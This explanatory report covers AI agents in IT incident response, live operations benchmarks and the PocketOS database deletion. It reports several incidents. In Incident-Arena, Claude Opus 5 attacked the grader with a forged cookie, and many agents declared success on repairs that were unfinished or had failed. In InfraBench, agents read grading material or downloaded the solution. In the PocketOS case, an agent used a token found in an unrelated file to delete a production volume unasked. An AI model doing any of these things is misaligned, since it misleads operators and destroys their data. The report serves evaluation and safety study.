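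Palcuie divides incident response into observing, working out what the observations mean, deciding and acting. He calls Claude superhuman at observing, because it can query many systems at once and read thousands of lines of logs without getting tired. When Claude Opus 4.5 was returning server errors on New Year's Eve, he asked Claude to investigate. It traced the errors to the code that handles images and found that the failing requests it examined had exactly 22 images each. About 200 accounts were sending such requests. Claude then found that these accounts belonged to a group of roughly 4,000, created at nine a minute, most of which had never sent a request, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors and reported a bug to the API team.

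Claude does worse at interpreting what it finds. Anthropic's servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed in the KV cache. If the cache breaks, the servers have to process many prompts again. On Palcuie's graph, the number of requests then doubles at the moment the errors appear. Claude concludes every time that demand has grown and that Anthropic needs more servers, although the broken cache caused the extra work. An operator could distinguish a broken cache from growing demand by checking whether users had sent more prompts.

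Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. Adding the explanation to its written instructions helps with this fault, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations. A new colleague would probably believe the capacity story too. The online shop's autoscaler made a similar mistake but, unlike Claude, didn't give a convincing explanation for it. Palcuie sees the same weakness in the incident reports Claude drafts, which tend to settle on a single cause. His team now tells Claude to leave a to-do for a person wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat a report as official until people have resolved every to-do. The recording came out in August 2026, and newer models may interpret such graphs better.

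Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that giving Google engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident reduced the average time to mitigate it by 10%. They measured this in an A/B test, in which some incidents got the hypothesis and others didn't. For an outage that would otherwise last an hour, 10% is six minutes, far less than the reduction from hours to minutes that vendors promise. Google also credits dashboards that collect the evidence for each incident with a reduction of about 44%, but only for incidents the dashboards support, and it doesn't describe an A/B test for that figure.

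Some agents suggest ways to cut costs. In TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, Natan Yellin, who heads the agent company Robusta, says that after its agent looked for the noisiest logs at two large companies, one cut its logging bill by 20% with a single change and the other by 30% with two. A wrong suggestion does little harm as long as an engineer reads it before changing anything.

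### Agents that make changes after approval

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells an operations agent that went from advising to making approved changes within a year. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026) describes the version that AWS released to all customers in April, after a preview in December 2025. The agent learns how a customer's applications depend on one another and compares monitoring data with code and recent releases. According to AWS, it then writes a repair plan that includes steps for checking the result and undoing the change. During the preview, AWS advised customers not to give the agent any permission to modify or delete resources.

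By August 2026 the agent could also carry out a plan itself. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, explains how AWS limits this. The customer first assigns the agent a role that sets the maximum permissions it can ever have. An operator must then approve each change, and the agent receives only the permissions for the approved operations. If the online shop used this agent, an engineer could approve the new pool size without letting the agent restart the database.

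LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, requires a person to approve every change an agent proposes to its production data. In a stricter version of the procedure, the person who proposed a change can't also approve it. Just before making an approved change, LegalZoom reads the data again and rejects the change if the data has changed since the proposal. Suppose the shop's agent proposes at 02:10 to raise the pool from 4 to 40. A colleague sets it to 30 at 02:15 because the database is near its limit, and the engineer on call approves the agent's proposal at 02:20. This procedure would reject the change because the pool is no longer set to 4.

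LegalZoom accepts that each approval takes time and that a small team may not have a second person awake to give it. It considers the delay reasonable for changes to production data, but not necessarily for frequent, low-stakes changes.

An approval helps only if the approver would notice a mistake. Budichenko (2026), in slides for a conference of reliability engineers, recommends using agents to sort alerts and do initial analysis, but warns that people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions". In Palcuie's cache failure, for example, if Claude proposed adding servers, a new engineer would see requests and errors rising together on the graph and might approve the wrong repair. A second approver adds little protection if both look at the same graph.

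### Agents that act without approval

Google gives the clearest account of an agent that changes live systems without human approval. Its AI Operator makes repairs on its own in minor incidents, but an engineer must still approve critical operations. If AI Operator cannot find the cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it passes the case to an engineer with a record of what it has tried. Engineers can stop all agents' actions at once with an emergency control called the Red Button. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that agents should eventually handle routine incidents alone, such as local capacity shortages and known, short-lived failures.

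Google says its agent, AI Operator, has worked on thousands of incidents. Google developed the agent for its own operations, but the company also sells AI models and cloud services. The paper does not report how many of these incidents involved the agent acting without approval, or how often it was wrong. It includes one case in which the agent misdiagnosed the fault and failed to repair it. A second model then criticised the agent's reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improvement.

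Itiel Shwartz, co-founder of Komodor, which sells an operations agent, told TechTarget that "for something like 30% of the cases" the agent solves the problem by itself and only informs a person. The article's examples of suitable work are rollbacks, restarts and capacity changes, much of which older automation already does. Buyers would need to know how many of the 30% a script could have solved, and what happened when the agent was wrong. "Solved" might only mean that the alert cleared, as it did when the online shop's autoscaler added servers. Shwartz also says that companies often neglect to validate accuracy, and that agents start to invent things when they get too much data.

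At AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2026, the agent company NeuBird introduced a product that takes the incident commander's role and calls in people when it needs their judgment. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), the company's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, says the agent can also pick up a newly published vulnerability, find a patch, help build it and roll it out autonomously, "with their approvals and gates in a matter of milliseconds to seconds". A person cannot read and approve a patch in milliseconds, so either the customer has approved such patches in advance or the figure leaves out the wait for approval. A staged rollout also takes longer than seconds. The article comes from an interview programme that is a paid media partner of the conference.

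AWS presented Ops Agent, the successor to DevOps Agent, at the same event. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), it can review changes before release and help investigate and resolve problems. The word "help" leaves open whether it may make any change by itself. In August, DevOps Agent still needed approval for each change. Delta Air Lines, which also spoke at the conference, keeps its agents under human supervision and built a switch that cuts off an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold. Cox Automotive had paused its wider use of AI until it had set up identity controls and limits.

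AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that lack of trust keeps customers from putting agents into production. In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, he illustrates the problem with an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps. If any mistake ruins the task, the chance of success over n steps is

P(success) = (1 − 0.001)^n

For 1,000 steps this gives about 37%, close to the 35% that Garman mentions. An agent would still resolve a 20-step incident 98% of the time. The formula also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes along the way, but an agent that checks its own repair can sometimes do so. Garman's example fits an agent that works unattended for a long time better than it fits one that handles a single alert.

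His proposed solution is AWS Greenlight, which TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026) says is in public preview. Customers describe their rules in ordinary language, Greenlight translates them into mathematical logic, and a program checks the agent's actions against the translation. AWS claims that this makes it impossible for the agent to break a specified rule. But the proof covers only the rule as translated, and only the rules that somebody has thought of or Greenlight has inferred. If the shop forbade pools smaller than 20, for example, an agent could still restart the database during peak hours without breaking that rule.

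None of these companies provides data on an agent at the fourth degree, where the agent plans the whole response and tries something else if a repair fails. AI Operator makes a new plan when an alert persists, but Google places it at the second and third levels.

### Automation in physical infrastructure

Power stations, telephone networks and factories were automated long before websites were. The computers that control their equipment are called operational technology. A typical controller measures a few quantities and adjusts a fixed set of outputs, such as how far a valve opens or how fast a pump runs. Some newer controllers learn from data, and their makers call them AI, but they are not language models that decide which tool to use next.

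Google uses a learned controller, developed by its laboratory DeepMind, to cool its data centres. At first the system only recommended settings to the operators, but in 2018 Google let it apply them directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones within the safety limits. The local control system then checked them again, and operators could take over at any time. Google reported that the system saved about 30% of cooling energy on average. It was allowed to act within fixed limits years before language-model agents existed, but it could not investigate a broken pump or write a new procedure.

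Many refineries and chemical plants use an optimiser called model predictive control. It has a mathematical model of the plant, and at each step it looks for the sequence of control moves that minimises

sum of (predicted value − target value)² + penalty for large moves

while keeping every temperature, pressure and valve position within its limits. It makes only the first move, measures the result and calculates again. Other plants have tried controllers that learn by trial and error. In 2022 Yokogawa, which sells industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR reported that one had run a distillation process by itself for 35 days.

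Engineers can list every command an optimiser may send. They could restrict a language-model agent in the same way, by giving it a tool that changes only three settings. But the agent would then lose most of its advantage over an optimiser, which is the ability to read a maintenance log, consider an unusual fault and choose an action that nobody programmed.

The TM Forum, a telecom industry association, publishes a scale for network automation that runs from level 0, where people do all the work, to level 5, where the network runs itself in every situation. Operators can rate each task separately, so a network may reach level 4 for saving energy and level 2 for repairing faults. These levels don't match Google's. At the TM Forum's level 2, a system may correct some conditions without approval, while Google's L2 requires a person to approve every plan. A high level also doesn't mean that a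 network uses a language model. Mobile base stations, for example, have long used ordinary algorithms to update their own lists of neighbouring stations.

Much of the automation in a power grid acts faster than people or language models can. When a tree falls on a high-voltage line, a protective relay detects the abnormal current and opens a circuit breaker, often within a tenth of a second. Every few seconds, a program adjusts the output of power stations to keep supply equal to demand. A language model may need several seconds to read the measurements and produce an answer. It could help with slower work, such as planning which line to switch off for maintenance, where a dispatcher has time to check the plan.

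Water systems also use simple controllers for fast work, such as starting a pump when a tank runs low or adjusting the chlorine dose. An agent could detect that a pump has been running longer each night and flag a possible leak. Closing a valve to isolate the leak is riskier, because closing it too quickly can cause a pressure wave that bursts the pipe.

None of the agents described above is reported to have authority over physical equipment, with or without supervision. But their operators run software, so they are little evidence of what telecom companies, utilities and factories may be doing with language models. The cooling system and the distillation process are evidence that a machine can act on equipment without approval, but not that a language-model agent can do so safely.

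Mistakes are also harder to correct in physical systems. The online shop can restore an old configuration file in seconds. A utility that overloads and destroys a large transformer may wait more than a year for a new one, and nobody can recall untreated water that people have already drunk. Even a reversible action, such as letting a furnace cool down, can take hours to undo.

Much of the equipment is also decades old. Modbus, a 1979 protocol that many plants still use, has no built-in way to verify who is sending a command, so any computer that can reach a controller using it may be able to change the controller's settings. Google's agents send their requests to a program that checks them and does a trial run first. An old pump controller can't do either, so the plant would need a separate device in front of it to block dangerous commands.

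Engineers certify safety functions separately where a failure could injure people. Under the international standard IEC 61508, a function that works continuously at the third of four safety levels must average fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, or about 1,100 years. No trial run could show that directly, so engineers analyse the design, the parts and the ways each part can fail. They have no comparable method for a language model, because they can observe its behaviour but not derive it from the design. A plant can still let an agent adjust settings below the point where an independent, certified shutdown system acts. A bad decision might then ruin a batch of chemicals, but the shutdown system would stop the reactor before it burst.

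## How well do agents keep a live system running in tests?

Companies rarely publish their agents' error rates, but researchers can measure error rates by breaking test systems on purpose and counting how often an agent repairs the damage. In the tests published in 2026, the highest repair rate in each test ranged from about 2% of faults to more than three quarters, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

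### How a live benchmark works

A live benchmark tests the agent on a running application. The researchers install the application on a test cluster, usually with Kubernetes, and start a program that imitates its users. Once everything is healthy, they inject a fault. The agent gets a short task description or a list of alerts, and tools to read measurements and logs and to change the system. When the agent says it has finished or runs out of time, a program checks the system. The researchers then rebuild everything so that damage from one trial cannot affect the next.

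Such a test, based on the online shop's incident, would run four application servers and a database, with 200 requests per second and a connection pool of 4. Checking whether the agent has fixed the fault is harder than setting this up. If the agent adds two servers, as the autoscaler did, the repair passes a check of the alert but fails a check of the pool setting. If the agent instead sets the pool to 40 on the running servers but doesn't update the configuration file, the repair passes both checks, and only a check made after restarting the servers would show that the fault comes back.

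AIOpsLab and ITBench, two earlier benchmarks from 2025, used simple checks to decide whether a repair had worked. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent passes a repair task in AIOpsLab if every service is running afterwards, and in ITBench if the alert has cleared. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program that just keeps restarting pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs software, can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without removing the fault. In both benchmarks, the fault injector was also visible on the cluster, so an agent could find it and switch it off, which it could not do with a real fault. AIOpsLab also scores detecting a fault, locating it, identifying its cause and repairing it as four separate tasks, whereas an operator uses what she learns in one step for the next.

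### SREGym: single incidents with background noise

Clark and colleagues published SREGym in May 2026 to correct these weaknesses. Of its 90 problems, 34 come from the two older benchmarks, 43 resemble those but use other applications or components, and 13 involve new kinds of failure. The test applications include a hotel booking site and a social network. An agent has 30 minutes for each problem and may run any command in kubectl, the standard tool for controlling Kubernetes. It first submits a written diagnosis and later declares the repair finished.

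A program decides whether the repair worked by checking that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. A diagnosis is harder to grade, since two engineers may describe the same cause in different words. Clark and colleagues therefore have a language model answer nine yes-or-no questions about each diagnosis. The questions fall into three groups, covering where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects reach. The score is

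S = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) ÷ 3

where each s is the share of questions in one group that the model answers with yes. The threshold for a pass is 7/9. An agent that gets one group completely wrong can reach only 6/9, so it fails even if the rest is perfect. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the grading model agreed with a human expert on 95.

The researchers ran each problem three times on a quiet system and three times with noise, meaning small disturbances that go away by themselves, such as a pod that crashes and restarts. They started two of these disturbances at random every five minutes.

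| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, quiet / noisy | Successful repair, quiet / noisy | Both, quiet / noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

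Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents, while researchers built Stratus for operations. Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. Clark and colleagues found that the agents always pursued the first plausible anomaly they saw. Several times an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it as unrelated to the disturbance it was investigating.

The agents also repaired many failures they had misdiagnosed. On the quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5% of the failures but both diagnosed and repaired only 54.8%, so in nearly a quarter of all runs it succeeded after a wrong diagnosis. In some of these runs it recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, and in others it noticed that the failure persisted and kept trying. Stratus can undo a failed repair, and it made an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, against 1.9 after a correct one. A repair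 after a wrong diagnosis still restores service for the shop's customers, but it leaves the engineer who has to prevent the next incident with a wrong account of this one. Depending on the agent and the noise, the agents repaired between 68% and 89% of the failures they diagnosed correctly.

The agents did much worse on the 13 new kinds of failure. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 61% of the problems from the older benchmarks and 28% of the new ones, while Codex's rate fell from 58% to 15%. In one of the new problems, a disk intermittently fails to read data. Stratus and Claude Code each attempted it three times, and both blamed the application every time and never proposed examining the disk.

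Another new problem is a metastable failure, in which a system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. On the hotel booking site, each service waits only 50 milliseconds for another service to answer, then retries up to 30 times. At 3,000 requests per second, a brief load on the processors delays the answers. The services retry all at once, which keeps the answers late even after the processors are free again. The agents usually found the retry settings, but none identified both the settings and the shortage of computing resources that together caused the collapse.

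The figures for the new failures come from only 39 runs per agent and condition. Claude Code did better on these failures with noise (49%) than without (28%). Noise is unlikely to help an agent, so this difference gives an idea of how much chance affects the results. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

### Incident-Arena: the repair has to last

In Incident-Arena, from October 2026, Fu and colleagues tested newer models with a stricter check. It has only 20 tasks, all written by people. Thirteen run on an imitation of the workplace chat program Slack, six on a business administration system and one on software for online shops. In several, the connection pool is too small for the traffic, much as in the shop's incident. The agent has an hour and narrow permissions. On some tasks, it can use only a few specific repair commands.

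After the agent stops, the checking program keeps the traffic running for three minutes and measures response times, errors and the share of requests that succeed. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds, and looks for damaged data and changes outside the task's permitted scope. The agent has to pass every check. For each task, Fu and colleagues confirmed that a correct scripted repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

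Ten models ran each task three times at every available reasoning setting, for a total of 3,000 trials. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing about 64% of trials in its strongest configuration, although the paper gives 60% and 65% elsewhere. Averaged over all reasoning settings, it passed 59% of its trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%, while the two weakest models passed about 26%. Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, passed 36%, so a single new version can make a large difference.

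The mean pass rate over all trials is probably 38%, because the paper's table of verdicts lists 1,139 passes and the individual models' results add up to the same number. But the failure analysis covers 1,948 trials, which would leave a pass rate of only 35%, so the failure counts are slightly uncertain.

| What went wrong | Failures in which it happened | Share of failures, each counted once |
|---|---|---|
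| The agent never declared the repair finished | 317 | 16% |
| It changed something outside the permitted scope | 448 | 22% |
| The injected fault or the damage it had done was still there | 809 | 9% |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the fault's next trigger | 782 | 27% |
| The agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy | 756 | 24% |

A failure can appear in several rows of the middle column. The last column is derived from the results for each model. For that column, Fu and colleagues assigned each failure only to the first class that fitted, so a class with a high count can have a low share.

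In 55% of the trials with a usable record, the agent carried out every step of the correct repair, yet only 59% of those trials passed. Agents made their first correct change quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes, and the problems came later. Of the 672 trials that failed despite a complete repair, about half failed only because the service had not recovered. Sometimes a queue was still emptying when the agent declared success. More often, the fault had left duplicate records or a backlog that the agent did not clean up.

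Nearly all of the others failed a safety check, in many cases because the agent broke its own fix. In 38 trials, the agent set a connection pool correctly and then raised it above the permitted maximum. The equivalent in the shop would be restoring the pool to 40 and then raising it to 400, which could exhaust the database's connections.

Agents that declared success within two minutes of completing the repair passed 72% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 19%. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should check the repair under traffic and then leave it alone. They found the same pattern among trials of the same task, so the slow agents didn't simply have harder tasks. But the delay may not have caused the failures, since an agent may keep working because it sees that the service has not recovered.

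Twelve of the tasks contain more than one fault. In 595 trials of these tasks, the agent made only part of the repair, and in 549 of those trials it declared the work complete anyway. Only 15 of the 595 passed. More reasoning helped little. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the average cost per trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38.

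Averages also conceal large differences between tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed three tasks in all 15 trials and failed four others every time. On one task where it always succeeded, Opus 5.5 always failed, and on one where GPT-6 Astra always failed, Opus 5.5 passed 87% of the time. To estimate how often a model would solve the same task five times in a row, Fu and colleagues raise its pass rate p on each task to the fifth power and average over the 20 tasks:

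mean of p⁵ over all tasks

For GPT-6 Astra, this gives 33%. If it had passed every task at its average rate of 59%, the result would have been only 7%. An operator could use such an uneven model if she knew in advance which incidents it handles well, but she has no pass rate for a new incident.

### Passing without doing the repair

Agents sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means getting a passing grade without doing the task. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues left out part of the instructions on what the agent should submit. Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading pod by forging a login cookie and sending the pod a data file containing code, which the pod ran when it opened the file. The researchers corrected the task and used agents to look for other ways to cheat.

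Fu and colleagues asked four models to read the records from the final version and rate how suspicious each trial was. The ratings differed too much to establish how often the agents tried to cheat. Among the 2,272 trials that all four models rated, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% as suspicious or worse and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%. Estimates of serious attempts to trick the checks ranged from none to 3.2%, and even the highest estimate is too small to explain most of the passes.

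An agent can also report a repair that never happened without intending to deceive anyone. To test their checks, Fu and colleagues changed one task so that a hidden program restored the fault about once a second, which meant no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials the agent still reported success, each time because a test happened to work before the fault returned. The checks marked all 11 as failures, but a company that relied on the agent's closing message would have thought the fault was fixed.

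### SRE-Marathon: many faults at once

In both SREGym and Incident-Arena, an agent handles one incident and stops. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the agent in charge of an application for 90 minutes. During the first hour, the researchers inject about 60 faults at an increasing rate, with about six active at a time and sometimes as many as eleven. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the researchers remove it. Many arrive as ordinary updates to the code or configuration, and the faulty code has passed the usual automatic tests. Nobody tells the agent that a fault has started. It sees only a growing list of alerts and has to work out which belong together.

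The results depend heavily on the test conditions. The researchers started the agent every two minutes and stopped it after 110 seconds, though it could keep notes for the next turn. They used two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of less than $8 per run, and acknowledge that neither is among the most capable.

The score follows each fault through three stages. An agent has correlated a fault if it reports an incident containing at least one of the fault's alerts, and each reported incident can count for only one fault. It has located the fault if it names the right service and the exact thing that is wrong with it, such as a setting or a program version. It has repaired the fault if the symptoms disappear and stay away before the researchers remove the fault themselves. Each stage is worth a third of a point, and a later stage counts only if the agent has passed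 the earlier ones. For N faults, the score is

Score = 100 × (1 − d ÷ 2) × (C + L + R) ÷ (3 × N)

Here C is the number of faults the agent correlated, L is the number of those it also located, and R is the number of those it also repaired. The value of d is 1 if the agent ever attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that correlates 40 of 60 faults, locates 25 of those 40 and repairs 3 of those 25 would score 100 × (40 + 25 + 3) ÷ 180, or 37.8. One attempt at a forbidden action would halve the score to 18.9, even if a safeguard blocked it. No agent in the experiment made such an attempt.

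The highest score was 41.3, but hardly any of it came from repairs. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults, and only the winner, Keep-agent, took any fault through all three stages. It did this once with Kimi K2.5 and twice with GPT-5.6 Luna. Under the scoring formula, an agent that correlated every fault and never touched the system would get 33.3. ORBIT scored about 26, almost entirely by correlating faults.

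Under this much time pressure, older automation did better than most agents. A program that uses no language model came second, with a score of 33.5. It looks up an action for each alert in a fixed table, then rolls the service back, adds copies or restarts it. Keep-agent also relies heavily on fixed rules, which group the alerts. In each turn, a program then collects data and a model makes a single plan from it. Claude Code and Codex, which chose their own steps, scored between 8 and 20.

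Some methods left users worse off than if nobody had acted. Tian and colleagues compared the number of failed or slow requests under each method with the number in a run without any intervention. The program with the fixed table increased that number by 11%. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine model-based methods also increased it, one of them by 50%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, eight of the nine reduced it, by up to 23%.

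One of Claude Code's runs shows how the time limit can deny an agent credit for the right repair. The fault was a bad program version, which called for a rollback to the previous one. Claude Code identified the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a third change that the safeguards rejected. It rolled the service back in minute 52. The researchers removed the fault in minute 54, before the rollback had taken effect, so Claude Code earned no credit. In a real incident, the same rollback would probably have ended the outage.

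Tian and colleagues also ran shorter tests in which the faults stayed until the end. A simple agent with Kimi K2.5 repaired 50% of the faults when there were five, 18% when there were ten, and 0.6% in the full marathon. The shorter tests differed in other ways, including how long each fault lasted, so the number of faults cannot explain the whole drop. But the shorter tests do show that the near-total failure in the marathon depends on the pace of the test. Real services seldom have six unrelated faults at once. Neither SRE-Marathon nor Incident-Arena measured how human engineers would do.

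A newer model would probably score higher, but we can't estimate how much higher from Incident-Arena. Agents in that test typically took 3.3 minutes to make their first correct change, nearly twice as long as a whole turn in SRE-Marathon.

### Human administrators, false alarms and cleaning up

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with human database administrators on 106 faults in running PostgreSQL databases, and requires each repair to respect safety constraints. The humans safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. Over all 848 automated runs, the systems diagnosed the fault in 32.7%, repaired it in 19.6% and repaired it safely in 12.4%, so more than a third of their repairs broke a safety constraint.

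The gap between people and agents is too large to be due to chance, but skill may not fully explain it, because it also depends on conditions such as how long the administrators had and how well they knew the databases. The agents included two based on GPT-5.5, so the benchmark also predates the strongest models in Incident-Arena. *DiagDBench* (2026), a newer benchmark with 454 test cases on two database systems, likewise finds persistent limits in database agents.

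All these tests contain a fault, so they don't penalize an agent that always finds something wrong. Suppose 40 of the shop's next 100 alerts are false alarms, and the agent changes a setting in half of them. It will have made 20 unnecessary changes to a healthy system, which a benchmark without false alarms would not reveal. Fu and colleagues compared 13 benchmarks and found only one with a full set of healthy cases. That benchmark, ORCA-bench by Gong and colleagues, includes 195 healthy cases alongside 884 incidents. Its agents only diagnose from recorded data and don't repair anything. The weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

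*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what an operator still has to do after the service is back. The researchers gave 18 combinations of agent and model full control of the test machines, typically for 30 minutes, and ran each combination three times on 12 tasks. The tasks include starting a server by remote control, recovering a damaged database and repairing a storage system that has lost a disk. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. Its average score was higher, at 89.2%, because partly finished tasks earn some credit.

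Across all combinations, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last and 38.9% of the checks on whether they had cleaned up. The cleanup figure comes from just two tasks, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. One reproduces an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a shared registry. The strongest attempts got the data flowing again but left the marker for an open incident in place. Only 1 of 54 attempts removed it. A leftover marker might be harmless, or it might lead the next engineer to look for a fault that no longer exists.

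An agent can also do damage while only investigating. In the database task, the most recent changes existed only in a log file next to the database. Opening the database before copying this file could erase the evidence needed for recovery, and 13 of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once.

Gao and colleagues also had a model review the agents' commands for dangerous behaviour. It found 27 cases among 16,511 commands, and 22 of those were attempts to find or read the grading material. One combination ran the grading program itself, and another downloaded the published solution. Gao and colleagues disclosed these results but kept them in the scores. The review did not cover every command reliably, so 27 is a minimum.

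### Why the scores differ

The figures in the last column of the table measure different things and do not form a ranking.

| Benchmark | Task | What counts as success | Access and time | Models | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | 90 separate incidents | Fault gone and system healthy | Any kubectl command, 30 minutes | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | 78.5% repaired, 60.7% diagnosed and repaired |
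| Incident-Arena | 20 separate incidents | Healthy under traffic, durable and within scope | Narrow permissions, 60 minutes | Ten, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | About 64% |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 overlapping faults per run | A third of a point each for correlating, locating and repairing a fault | 19 tools, 110 seconds per turn | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3 of 100 points, at most 2.4% repaired |
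| InfraBench | 12 infrastructure tasks | Every check passed, including durability and cleanup where they apply | Full control, typically 30 minutes | 18 combinations, including Claude Fable 5 | 77.8% perfect |
| DBA-Bench | 106 database faults | Recovery without breaking a safety constraint | Read and write access to a running database | Eight systems, two of them based on GPT-5.5 | 17.9%, against 93.4% for people |

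A few models appear in more than one benchmark, and their scores vary widely depending on the test. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 76% of the failures in SREGym without noise but completed 36% of its attempts in InfraBench perfectly. With Opus 5, it completed 72% in InfraBench and passed 36% in Incident-Arena. Kimi K2.5 repaired about 40% of the failures in SREGym and at most 2.3% in SRE-Marathon. A company that read only one of these results could misjudge how reliable the model is.

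Grading accounts for part of the difference in scores. In InfraBench, an attempt that restores the service but leaves the incident marker behind does not count as perfect, whereas a check like ITBench's would pass it as soon as the alert cleared. The kind of fault also matters, as the drop in scores on SREGym's new failures shows. Incident-Arena has stricter checks than SREGym but was run with newer models, so the best scores on the two tests look closer than their difficulty would suggest.

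The choice of model also affects scores within a single benchmark. In InfraBench, 36% of Claude Code's attempts were perfect with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 78% with Fable 5. Better models will therefore probably raise all of these scores, but a benchmark with 12 or 20 tasks is too small to measure precisely how fast.

Broad permissions can make a task easier by giving the agent more ways to repair the fault. Incident-Arena varies both the permissions and the faults from task to task, so its results don't show how much the permissions alone matter.

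The tests' time limits are the hardest part to compare with real work. An agent that needs ten minutes to repair a fault can pass in SREGym and Incident-Arena, but in SRE-Marathon the fault may have disappeared by then. The online shop would still benefit from a repair after ten minutes, as long as the agent leaves the system alone once the system works.

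## How do agents damage the systems they operate?

Many of the failed repairs in the benchmarks would only have made an outage longer. But agents with access to real systems have sometimes deleted a working database, usually while doing a different job. The best-documented case involves PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records.

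### How PocketOS lost its database

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion of PocketOS's production data to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what is known comes from two people with an interest in the matter. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane blames Cursor and the database host, Railway, and says he has contacted lawyers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

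The agent found mismatched login details while working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the live system. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database. Crane is the only first-hand source for this step, but both men write that nobody had asked for a deletion. The model failed here because it should have asked the user about the mismatch. A test could give an agent a similar task with a wrong password and check whether it reports the problem or starts deleting things.

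To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. He writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, but he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that this token had the broadest access possible.

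A token limited to staging would probably have stopped the deletion, so both the permissions and the model failed. A company can find overly broad permissions without using AI, by collecting every credential the agent could reach and trying forbidden operations with each one on a test copy of the system. To test the model, the company can leave a working token in an unrelated file and see whether the agent uses it.

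The agent then sent Railway a single request, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds. Someone who deletes a volume on Railway's website has 48 hours to undo it, but the API, which the agent used, deleted the volume at once. Testing the same request on a disposable volume would have revealed that the API deleted volumes without a delay. Neither account explains how an agent working in staging got the identifier of a production volume.

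When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake can write something plausible that doesn't match what happened. The agent also quoted a rule it had broken. That rule forbade destructive git commands, which act on the stored versions of a program's code, but the agent had deleted a disk by other means. A written rule can fail because the model ignores it or because its wording doesn't quite cover the case.

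Crane writes that Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy he could use was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the website, and Railway also keeps emergency copies at another site. Either way, PocketOS couldn't restore its recent data by itself, which is a failure of the storage design. The company would have noticed this earlier if it had deleted a test volume and tried to restore it.

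Crane writes that after more than 30 hours, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running on the old copy, with three months of reservations missing, and he had spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reports that systems were offline for more than 30 hours, but Crane doesn't claim this.

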